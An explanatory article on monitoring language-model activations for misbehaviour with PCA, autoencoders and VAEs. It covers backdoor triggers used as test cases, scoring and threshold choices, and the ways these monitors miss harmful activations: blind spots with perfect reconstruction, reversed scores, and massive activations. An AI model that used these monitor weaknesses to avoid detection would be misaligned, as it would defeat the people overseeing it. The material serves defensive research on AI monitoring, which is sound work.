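# Detecting misbehaviour in language model activations without labels: PCA, autoencoders and variational autoencoders

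## Activations, normal-only training and the terms used to score a detector

Activation monitoring means checking a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, to catch harmful behaviour that its output may hide or has not yet shown. Most activation monitors are classifiers that developers train on examples of the harm they want to catch. Anomaly detectors need no such examples. Developers fit them on activations from normal, harmless use, and the detectors flag any new activation that looks unlike that data. Their main advantage is that developers don't have to foresee the harm, which matters because new attacks keep appearing. However, they measure only how unusual an activation is, and many unusual activations are harmless.

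Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the benign data vary most. An autoencoder (AE) is a small neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed form. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the input to a probability distribution instead of a single point. These standard methods usually flag an activation by its reconstruction error, the distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. A method trained only on benign activations should rebuild harmful ones badly, though this is not guaranteed.

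Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed this style of monitoring for advanced AI models. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report. ARC's running example is an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the cameras keep showing the diamond because it stays where it is. If a thief swaps in a fake, the cameras show the same picture for a different reason. Christiano proposes working out how the model normally arrives at its prediction, then checking whether that explanation also covers each new input. If $f$ is a number the model computes and $D$ is a set of trusted inputs, the question for a new input $x^*$ is how much of the gap $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from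 the reasons that explain the variation of $f$ on $D$.

A detector should flag an innocent-looking prompt if the model processes it in an unusual way, and pass a strange prompt if the model processes it in the ordinary way. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" in 2022 and listed the search for one among its main research problems. Detectors built on PCA or autoencoders use a statistical summary of benign activations in place of an explanation, and assume that a different internal process will produce statistically unusual activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) adopts this assumption as its working hypothesis. It notes that one of its detectors is a version of a method that Subedar and colleagues published for image models in 2019, before ARC's proposal.

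### What a detector reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, $d$ is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a standard transformer layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

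$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each module adds its output to the existing vectors, so $h_\ell$ is a running sum of the original token vectors and the module outputs so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and most detectors take their activations from it.

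A prompt of $T$ tokens gives $T$ such vectors at every layer, but a detector usually needs one vector of fixed length. The common solution is to keep only the last token's vector. In models that write text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's activation can reflect the whole text. The choice of text affects when a detector can raise an alarm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, record the activation at the final token of the model's response, after the answer is complete. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, also use last-token activations but aim to raise the alarm before the harmful output appears, which would let an operator stop the model instead of withholding a finished answer.

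Attention patterns are the other common input. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes two vectors per token, a query and a key. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $t'$ decides how heavily position $t$ draws on position $t'$. With the queries and keys as the columns of the matrices $Q$ and $K$, the pattern is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

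where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query or key vector, and the softmax makes every row of $A$ positive with a sum of one. The result is a $T \times T$ matrix. Written out row by row it becomes a vector, with 400 entries per head for a prompt of 20 tokens and 1,600 for a prompt of 40, so prompts of different lengths need padding or cropping before one detector can read them all.

Chaudhary and Barez instead rescale each row of raw match scores so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Two rows that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant become identical, so the detectors receive the relative shape of each row but not the absolute size of the scores.

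### Backdoors and triggers

To test a detector, researchers need misbehaviour that they can label with certainty. Natural misbehaviour is rare and often ambiguous, so they train a backdoor into a model, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Chaudhary and Barez's models include a version of Llama 2 with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" and a version of Llama 3 with the trigger "DEPLOYMENT". Because the experimenters know which prompts contain the trigger, they can check whether the detector was right to flag or not flag each one.

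ARC recommended backdoors as a test case for similar reasons. Two clearly different mechanisms drive the model's behaviour, it is easy to tell whether a detection method works, and researchers can build examples even in very small models. Detecting a triggered backdoor is also much easier than searching an idle model for one that may not exist, because the detector receives the triggered input and only has to recognise it.

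ARC also thought backdoors were far more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wanted to draw. A trigger word like "CalatheaOrnata" is also unusual text in itself, whatever the model does with it. A detector that flags it may be responding to the odd word, and might flag it just as readily if the word triggered nothing. Testing the detector on benign prompts with equally odd words would show whether this is happening.

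A detector can also recognise harmful subject matter but miss the change in the model's behaviour when a trigger is present. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes directions in activation space built from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words. These directions separated harmful prompts from benign ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one.

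Johnston and colleagues use character names instead of rare codewords. Their "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains one set of names and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains another. They distinguish backdoor detection, which typically assumes a rare word or pattern in the input, from anomaly detection, which makes no assumption about the source of the odd behaviour.

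### What "unsupervised" means

Papers on these detectors use "unsupervised" for more than one training setup. Benign-only training, also called one-class training, fits the detector only to harmless examples. Chen and colleagues describe the aim as using safe data to construct a score that is large for inputs atypical of that data.

Other researchers fit the detector on an unlabelled mixture of benign and harmful inputs. *Watch the Weights* reports results for PCA on such a mixture. The first two components separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones when the mixture contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10. PCA looks for directions of large variance, and ten prompts probably add too little variance to produce one of the first two components. Benign-only training doesn't depend on the number of harmful examples, because the detector is fitted before any harmful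 input arrives. Johnston and colleagues call a detector "online" if it has only trusted data and "offline" if it also gets the unlabelled test data. The online setting is harder, and they liken it to high-stakes use, where operators must catch anomalous behaviour the first time it occurs.

The natural alternative is a supervised probe, which learns from labelled harmful examples. It is often a linear classifier that turns an activation $x$ into a probability of harm, $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that harmful examples score high and benign ones score low. The probe learns which direction matters and can ignore variation in the others. A detector trained only on benign examples has no labels to identify that direction, so it will miss harmful activations that fall within the normal range and flag harmless inputs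 unlike those in its training data.

Those false alarms can be very common. Chen and colleagues set a threshold at which one of their detectors flagged 5% of familiar safe data, then tested it on harmless text from two sources absent from training. It flagged between 12% and 92% of that text, depending on the language model. Supervised probes also perform worse when benign inputs change, as the same paper points out, and they depend on future harms resembling the labelled ones.

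Benign-only training still requires a person to judge whether the training data is benign, because a detector fitted on data that includes harmful examples will learn to treat them as normal. Chen and colleagues' safe pool holds about 206,000 examples per model. Much of it is mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which needs little checking. It also contains the safe portions of two harm benchmarks and the model's correct refusals of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and someone had to separate these from the unsafe examples.

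Researchers often use harmful examples to choose settings, even when they train only on normal data. Chaudhary and Barez read activations at layer 9 because their analysis had found it particularly informative for detecting backdoors, which they could hardly have learned from benign prompts alone. Chen and colleagues did not tune the layer against their results, but they chose the other settings by AUROC, which requires harmful examples. The grid of settings for one of their methods, the one-class support vector machine, had 40 combinations. Published figures may therefore describe the version of a detector that did best on known harms, and an operator with no harmful examples could not choose settings this way.

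### From benign activations to an alarm

The experiments share most of one procedure:

1. Run the language model on trusted benign inputs and store the chosen activation or attention pattern for each.
2. Fit the detector on these vectors.
3. Give each new input $x$ an anomaly score $s(x)$, a number meant to be larger the less the input resembles the benign data.
4. Choose a threshold $\tau$ from the scores of benign examples.
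5. Raise an alarm when $s(x) > \tau$.

The fourth step should use examples that were not used to fit the detector. An autoencoder in particular can reconstruct its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training examples' low scores would produce too many alarms in use.

The threshold can be set at the mean of the benign scores plus $k$ standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, $k = 2$ would flag 2.3% of benign inputs and $k = 3$ about 0.1%. These percentages don't hold for distances and reconstruction errors, which cannot fall below zero and tend to have a long right tail. For an exponential distribution, a simple example of such a tail, the same thresholds flag 5.0% and 1.8%, so $k = 3$ gives more than ten times as many false alarms as it would under a bell curve.

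Setting the threshold at a quantile of the benign scores requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. To accept false alarms on a share $q$ of benign inputs, the operator sets $\tau$ at the $1 - q$ quantile. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the 90th percentile of scores on safe samples, so about one in ten similar inputs will set off the alarm. Extreme quantiles need a lot of data, since with 200 benign examples only ten scores lie above the 95th percentile.

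A detector's threshold has to be set separately for each model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate with the same method ranged from 18.9 on Google's Gemma 4 26B to 2,094 on OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Once there is a threshold, every test input falls into one of four cells, and the table of counts is the confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 200 harmful and 1,000 benign inputs:

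| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Benign | 100 (false positives) | 900 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of harmful inputs flagged | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of benign inputs flagged | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
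| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 160 / 260 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs judged correctly | 1,060 / 1,200 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of benign inputs passed | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.85 |

Accuracy overstates a detector's performance when one class dominates. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.83 on this test, because it would classify all 1,000 benign inputs correctly. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as for a coin toss. Precision falls as harmful inputs become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

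Chaudhary and Barez calculate "accuracy" on the harmful class alone, which makes it recall. A detector that flagged every input would score 1.00 on this measure, but its false positive rate would also be 1.00.

All of these figures change when the threshold moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over every possible threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. For example, if three harmful inputs score 9, 6 and 3, and four benign inputs score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the harmful input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

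Chance level is 0.5. A value well below that, as in some of Chaudhary and Barez's results, means harmful activations look more typical of the benign data than benign activations do. Reversing the score would then give a useful detector, but nobody could know to reverse it without testing on harmful examples.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would want to use. Two further measures fix either recall or the false positive rate and report the other. Recall at 5% false positives is the share of harmful inputs caught when the threshold is set to flag 5% of benign inputs. False positives at 95% recall, often written FPR@95, is the share of benign inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful inputs, so lower is better. If benign and harmful scores follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.90, recall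 at 5% false positives is only 57%, and catching 95% of the harmful inputs means flagging 43% of the benign ones.

Chen and colleagues report AUROC and recall at a 5% false positive rate, and they set the threshold for the recall figure using the test data. An operator has to set the threshold in advance using older benign inputs, and the false positive rate in use will drift away from 5% as the inputs change.

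## How PCA, autoencoders and variational autoencoders score an activation, and what escapes them

The threshold and every entry in the confusion matrix depend on the score $s(x)$, and the same method can be used with different scores. Two developers can fit PCA to the same benign activations and build detectors that rank new inputs in opposite orders, because one measures how far an activation lies along the directions PCA keeps and the other measures the size of the part PCA leaves out.

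### Two scores from one PCA

PCA begins with $n$ benign activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, their mean $\bar{x}$ and their covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top .$$

The eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ of $\Sigma$ are the orthogonal directions that PCA looks for. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the benign data along $u_j$, and the numbering runs from the largest variance to the smallest. A new activation $x$ has the coordinate $t_j = u_j^\top(x-\bar{x})$ along direction $j$. The developer keeps the first $r$ directions, often as many as it takes to cover a chosen share of the total variance, and rebuilds the activation from those coordinates alone:

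$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{j=1}^{r} t_j u_j .$$

Because the directions are orthogonal, the squared reconstruction error is just the sum of the squared coordinates that PCA dropped. Engineers who monitor factories with PCA call it $Q$, or the squared prediction error. Their other score, Hotelling's $T^2$, uses only the coordinates that PCA kept, each divided by its benign variance:

$$Q(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \sum_{j>r} t_j^2, \qquad T^2(x) = \sum_{j\le r} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

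A simpler version of the second score, without the division, is the Euclidean distance from the benign mean within the retained subspace, $\sqrt{\sum_{j\le r} t_j^2}$.

*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) explains that, in a factory, $T^2$ tracks variation within the known operating range, while $Q$ detects events that break the usual correlations between sensors. *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats $Q$ as the default for one-class monitoring because $Q$ directly tests whether a sample leaves the subspace and doesn't require dividing by estimated variances. The paper recommends $T^2$ for anomalies that stay inside the subspace but take unusual values there. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) advises using both.

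Papers on language models are often less explicit about how they score an activation. Chaudhary and Barez write that their detectors flag elevated reconstruction errors, but their formula subtracts a backdoored attention pattern from a benign one, instead of subtracting a pattern's reconstruction from the pattern itself.

Suppose each activation has three coordinates. Across benign activations, these coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. PCA with $r=2$ keeps the first two directions, which hold 99.99% of the variance.

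| Point | Residual, $\sqrt{Q}$ | Plain distance in the subspace | $\sqrt{T^2}$ | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0.1), an ordinary benign point | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| (40, 0, 0) | 0 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The point (0, 0, 3) has a residual of 3 in a direction where benign points typically stray by 0.1, so a residual score flags it. Its distance inside the subspace is 0, so a detector using that distance would rank it as more normal than practically all the benign data. The point (40, 0, 0) lies four standard deviations from the mean within the subspace, but PCA reconstructs it exactly, so its residual is lower than the ordinary benign point's. The last row shows why $T^2$ divides by the variances. A distance of 5 is unremarkable when benign points commonly reach 10, but this point is five standard deviations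 from the mean along its own direction.

The number of retained components also changes the residual score. If the developer set PCA to retain 95% of the variance, it would keep only the first direction, which holds 99%. The residual would then combine the second and third coordinates, and ordinary benign points would have residuals of around 1. An activation at (0, 0, 1) is ten standard deviations from the mean, but its residual would also be 1, so the detector would not flag it.

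### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance treats every direction the way $T^2$ treats the retained ones:

$$M(x)^2 = (x-\bar{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j} = T^2(x) + \sum_{j>r}\frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

If the benign coordinates are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.4 gives false alarms on 1% of benign data. This threshold flags both (0, 0, 3), which scores 30, and (40, 0, 0), which scores 4.

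The formula gives the most weight to the directions with the least benign variance, which are the hardest to estimate. With 1,000 benign prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, so the formula would divide by zero in more than 3,000 directions. The common remedy is to add a small constant $\gamma$, called a ridge, to each $\lambda_j$, but this can change which activations score highest. With $\gamma = 1$ in the three-coordinate example, the score of (0, 0, 3) falls from 30 to 3.0, below that of (40, 0, 0), which stays at 4.0. Results for "Mahalanobis distance" in two papers may therefore come from quite different detectors.

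### Autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces PCA's projection with two learned functions. The encoder $g$ maps an activation of length $d$ to a code of length $r$, and the decoder $h$ maps the code back. Training adjusts both to minimise the average squared error on benign activations, and the same error on a new activation is the anomaly score:

$$L_{\mathrm{AE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - h(g(x_i))\rVert^2, \qquad s(x) = \lVert x - h(g(x))\rVert^2 .$$

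The code is normally much shorter than the activation. Without this bottleneck, the network could reach zero loss by copying its input, and it would copy harmful activations just as well. With a short code, it must rely on regularities in the benign data, which harmful activations will hopefully lack.

If $g$ and $h$ are linear, this reproduces PCA. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, set out the classical argument. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the first $r$ principal directions. At the best possible fit to centred data, the encoder's weights are $VC$ for some invertible $r \times r$ matrix $C$, and the decoder's are $C^{-1}V^\top$. The two multiply to

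$$VC\,C^{-1}V^\top = VV^\top,$$

which is PCA's own projection. The matrix $C$ cancels, so the linear autoencoder's error is exactly $Q$. However, $C$ does not cancel in the code itself. Training can settle on any $C$, which may stretch or rotate the code, so a plain distance between codes has no fixed meaning. A distance that divides by the benign covariance of the codes is safe, because stretching and rotating leave it unchanged.

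Non-linear layers let the autoencoder fit curved data. If benign points lie along the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, PCA with one component can only fit a straight line to them, while an autoencoder with a single code unit can learn the curve and reconstruct points anywhere along it.

### Variational autoencoders

A VAE's encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for each code unit $j$. The network draws a random code $z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j$, with each $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard bell curve, and decodes it. Apart from a constant, the training loss is

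$$L_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\nu}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-h(z)\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1\right)}_{\text{KL}} .$$

The constant $\nu$ is the variance of the noise the model assumes in the data. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the code's distribution is from the prior, a standard normal distribution in each unit. The term is zero only when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1, and then the code carries no information about the input. Training therefore balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the code close to the prior.

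Either term can serve as an anomaly score, and so can their sum. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (Ikeda, Tajiri and colleagues, 2018) uses the sum, which is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It also points out that the encoder has only learned to infer codes for normal inputs, so its code for an anomalous input contains errors that carry over into the score. Scores based on random codes also vary between runs, unless the developer decodes the mean code or averages over many draws.

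The linear case shows what each term measures. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, prove that a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder has its best fit at the solution of probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that describes the data as a bell curve in $d$ dimensions. That bell curve has variance $\lambda_j$ along each retained direction and the same variance $\nu$ along all the others. Their formula for the encoder gives

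$$\mu_j(x)^2 = \frac{\lambda_j-\nu}{\lambda_j^2}\,t_j^2 \approx \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j} \quad \text{when } \nu \ll \lambda_j,$$

so the part of the KL term that depends on the input is about half of $T^2$. The complete score is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(T^2(x) + \frac{Q(x)}{\nu}\right).$$

This is half a squared Mahalanobis distance in which all the dropped directions share one variance. In the three-coordinate example, $\nu$ is 0.01. For (0, 0, 3), the reconstruction term is 450 and the KL term is at its minimum. For (40, 0, 0), the KL term is 8 above its minimum and the reconstruction term barely changes, so a developer who scores only by reconstruction error would miss this point.

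The value of $\nu$ matters even if the developer never sets it. Adding a plain squared error to the KL term is the same as setting $\nu$ to 1/2. If the program averages the squared error over 4,096 coordinates but sums the KL term over the code, the effective $\nu$ is 2,048. In the linear model, a VAE cannot encode any direction whose benign variance is below $\nu$, because treating that variation as noise gives a lower loss. When code units carry no information, this is called "posterior collapse", and Lucas and colleagues found that the linear analysis also predicted it in deep, non-linear VAEs. A collapsed VAE still produces a score, but everything it ignores goes into the residual, where ordinary benign variation can hide an anomaly.

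### Why VAEs tend towards PCA's directions

Plain autoencoders have no preferred orientation for their code, because the decoder can undo any rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) show in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that VAEs do have a preferred orientation. They trace it to the independent noise that the encoder adds to each code unit, a shortcut that designers probably adopted for convenience.

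The noise makes reconstructions worse, and the $-\ln\sigma_j^2$ part of the KL term penalises reducing it. In effect, the VAE has a limited amount of precision to divide among its code units. Take a decoder that multiplies the first unit by the vector (4, −3, 5) and the second by (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths of these vectors are 50 and 3, so noise in the two units adds $50\sigma_1^2 + 3\sigma_2^2$ to the error. The best division gives the first unit much more precision, and the noise then adds 24.5 to the error, in units that depend on the total precision available. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5. Noise in either unit now adds substantially to the error, and the lowest achievable total is 52.4 in the same units.

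The loss is therefore lower for orientations in which some units matter a lot and others very little. Its minimum depends on the product of the vectors' lengths, which is smallest among all rotations when the vectors are orthogonal. PCA also chooses orthogonal directions in order of their effect on the reconstruction. For a non-linear decoder, the result holds locally because it concerns the decoder's slopes around each data point, so the preferred directions can change from one region to another. The proof applies to a simplified version of the loss, which assumes that each code unit is either precise or ignored. In the experiments, the simplified KL term was within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training.

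Rolínek and colleagues measured how far trained decoders were from orthogonal, where 0 is perfectly orthogonal. On synthetic data with a linear structure, a VAE with an adjusted weight on the KL term scored 0.00 and a plain autoencoder 0.33. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the VAE scored 1.36, the plain autoencoder 1.87 and a random decoder 2.11. A VAE variant whose noise could be correlated between units scored 2.02, which supports the explanation. On natural images, then, the VAE's decoder is closer to orthogonal than the plain autoencoder's but still far from fully orthogonal. For the linear case, Lucas and colleagues proved a stronger result, that the best VAE recovers the individual principal components, while a plain linear autoencoder finds only the subspace they span.

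When benign activations lie near a flat subspace, PCA and a VAE tend to keep the same directions and miss the same anomalies, so they are not independent checks. A VAE can still do better when the data is curved or when its score includes the KL term.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the benign data

In January 2025 Bouman and Heskes proved that a model fitted only to benign data can rebuild some very different data perfectly. Take any combination of the retained principal directions,

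$$a = \bar{x} + \sum_{j\le r} c_j u_j .$$

All of its dropped coordinates are zero, so $Q(a) = 0$ whatever the values of $c_j$. Its squared distance from benign example $x_i$, whose coordinates are $t_{ij}$, is

$$\lVert x_i-a\rVert^2 = Q(x_i) + \sum_{j\le r}(t_{ij}-c_j)^2 .$$

The benign examples occupy a limited region of the subspace. Moving outwards from the edge of that region, within the subspace, increases the second term for every example without limit. PCA can therefore perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from all the benign data, such as (40, 0, 0) or (40 million, 0, 0). Linear autoencoders use the same projection, so the proof covers them too.

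Bouman and Heskes prove, in a simple case, that a non-linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild points far from the normal data. Suppose all the normal points lie on part of the diagonal of a plane, and the autoencoder has one code unit with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that rebuilds the normal points perfectly keeps this unit in its positive range, where it behaves linearly. Points much further up the diagonal also keep the unit positive, so the network rebuilds them just as well. Bouman and Heskes expect larger ReLU networks to behave similarly, with no further units switching on or off beyond the edge of the data, so that the network acts as a linear map from there outwards.

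Their experiments support this. They trained small autoencoders on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and found an area well outside the data where reconstruction was nearly perfect, and better than in much of the area the data occupied. Networks with sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, had less of this problem. But when the data formed two separate clusters, the sigmoid network also reconstructed points in a band between them too well.

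They then trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. When they decoded a code outside the range of the training images' codes, they got a shape that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. After training on 0s and 1s, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for normal images. Copying can't explain these failures, because a two-number code is far too small for the network to copy its input.

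Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for these anomalies by decoding chosen codes, which is a good way to find images that the same network can rebuild. Their results therefore prove that blind spots exist, but not that harmful activations often fall in them. The failures also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One low-error region outside the bulk of the data contained diagonally drawn 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. An operator with only benign data cannot tell whether a detector's low-error regions contain acceptable variations like these or anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the code space for anomalies with low error before relying on a detector, using gradient-based optimisation when the code is too large to search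 on a grid.

PCA also has a direct remedy, because $T^2$ grows without limit as a point moves outwards along the retained directions. Distance between codes is less reliable in a non-linear autoencoder. The code for the blend of 0 and 1 lay on the border between the two groups of normal codes, so its distance from them would not have shown that it was abnormal.

### How a harmful activation can score lower than a benign one

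Anomalies don't have to be extreme or artificial to get a low score. Consider only the directions that PCA drops. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the harmful and benign means in those directions, and let $S_{\text{harm}}$ and $S_{\text{benign}}$ be the two covariance matrices there. The average residual scores are

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{harmful}] = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,S_{\text{harm}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{benign}] = \mathrm{tr}\,S_{\text{benign}},$$

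where the trace, tr, adds up the variances. Harmful activations score lower on average whenever their smaller spread outweighs their shift.

Suppose PCA drops ten directions, and the residual score is the sum of an activation's squared components along them. If benign activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, their average score is 10. Suppose harmful activations have a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each, and their mean is shifted by 2 along one direction. Their average score is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. If both groups are normally distributed, a supervised probe that uses the shifted direction has an AUROC of 0.96, while the residual score has an AUROC of about 0.25 because it is usually lower for harmful activations than for benign ones. Dividing by the benign variances would not help, since they are all equal to 1.

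This situation is plausible in tests on language models because benign sets tend to mix many topics and styles, while harmful test prompts often share a trigger or template and may vary much less. Chaudhary and Barez found reversed scores when they used PCA on the activations of a backdoored Llama 3, with an AUROC of 0.38.

### Massive activations

Massive activations in language models also affect all of these methods. At certain token positions, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than all the rest. Early MLP layers write these values into the residual stream, and they are often nearly the same whatever the text. They are connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from other positions regardless of their meaning.

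Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect variance. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first principal component accounts for 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and 92.7% at layer 3, where the second component accounts for 0.8%. The first component's share stays above 87% up to layer 8, and the model's final normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector, reduces it to 6%. In untrained copies of the model, the share never exceeds about 5%, so training causes this dominance. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the share reaches 99.9% in the middle of the network.

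PCA is particularly vulnerable to this because it works with squared values. Valla, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025) note in *Abnormal component analysis* that squaring amplifies outlying values, which then distort the principal directions. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 9,900. If all the other directions together have a variance of 100, the first component holds 99% of the total, even though it only separates the rare tokens from the rest.

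A developer who then kept 95% of the variance would keep only that direction, and $Q$ would contain everything else the model had computed about the text. $T^2$ would hardly react to ordinary tokens. They stay at 0 along the first direction, and one that moved to 50 would have a $T^2$ of 0.16. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, even a target of 90% would leave a single component.

Autoencoders have the same problem in their training loss. A network can remove most of the squared error by learning one direction, and its overall figures then look excellent. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have a very wide hidden layer with only a few units active on any input. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. If a network rebuilds the first component almost perfectly and that component holds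 a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the first component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

At $w_1 = 0.927$ the ratio is about 14, so 1% unexplained overall means about 14% unexplained outside the first component. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three of the models also used about 63 of their 64 active units for features partly aligned with the first component. Delisle and Tan did not test anomaly detectors, but the squared-error loss is the same, and an ordinary autoencoder with a short code has even less spare capacity.

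How far this matters for a detector depends on which tokens it reads. Delisle and Tan pooled all token positions, then repeated the measurement without the first token of each text:

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, then, a detector that reads only the last token should mostly avoid the problem, as long as the tokeniser adds its usual start-of-text marker. Without the marker, the share is still 91% after the first token is removed. In Qwen and Pythia, later tokens also carry massive activations, which affect a last-token detector if the benign prompts sometimes end on one of those tokens.

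### What centring, normalising and whitening change

Centring subtracts the benign mean, which removes whatever is the same in every activation. This is enough to remove a massive activation if every token the detector reads carries the same one. If only some tokens carry one, centring does not help, because the difference between tokens remains as variance. Delisle and Tan's percentages are all for centred activations.

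Dividing each activation by its length gives the rare, very large activations the same length as the rest. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise their inputs in this way. For one of these SAEs, the unexplained share outside the first component was 10.9 times the overall figure when measured on the original activations, and 1.03 times when measured on the normalised ones. However, normalising removes the activation's length from the detector's input. In the three-coordinate example, (40, 0, 0) and the harmless (8, 0, 0) both become (1, 0, 0).

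Whitening divides each principal coordinate by its benign standard deviation, after which ordinary distance equals Mahalanobis distance. Delisle and Tan set their ridge to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 3,583 directions outside the first component share only 0.1% of the variance, so this ridge is more than 300 times their average variance. Those directions therefore still count for much less than they would under full whitening. Even so, this partial whitening cut the SAE's error outside the first component by 39%, while its total error more than doubled.

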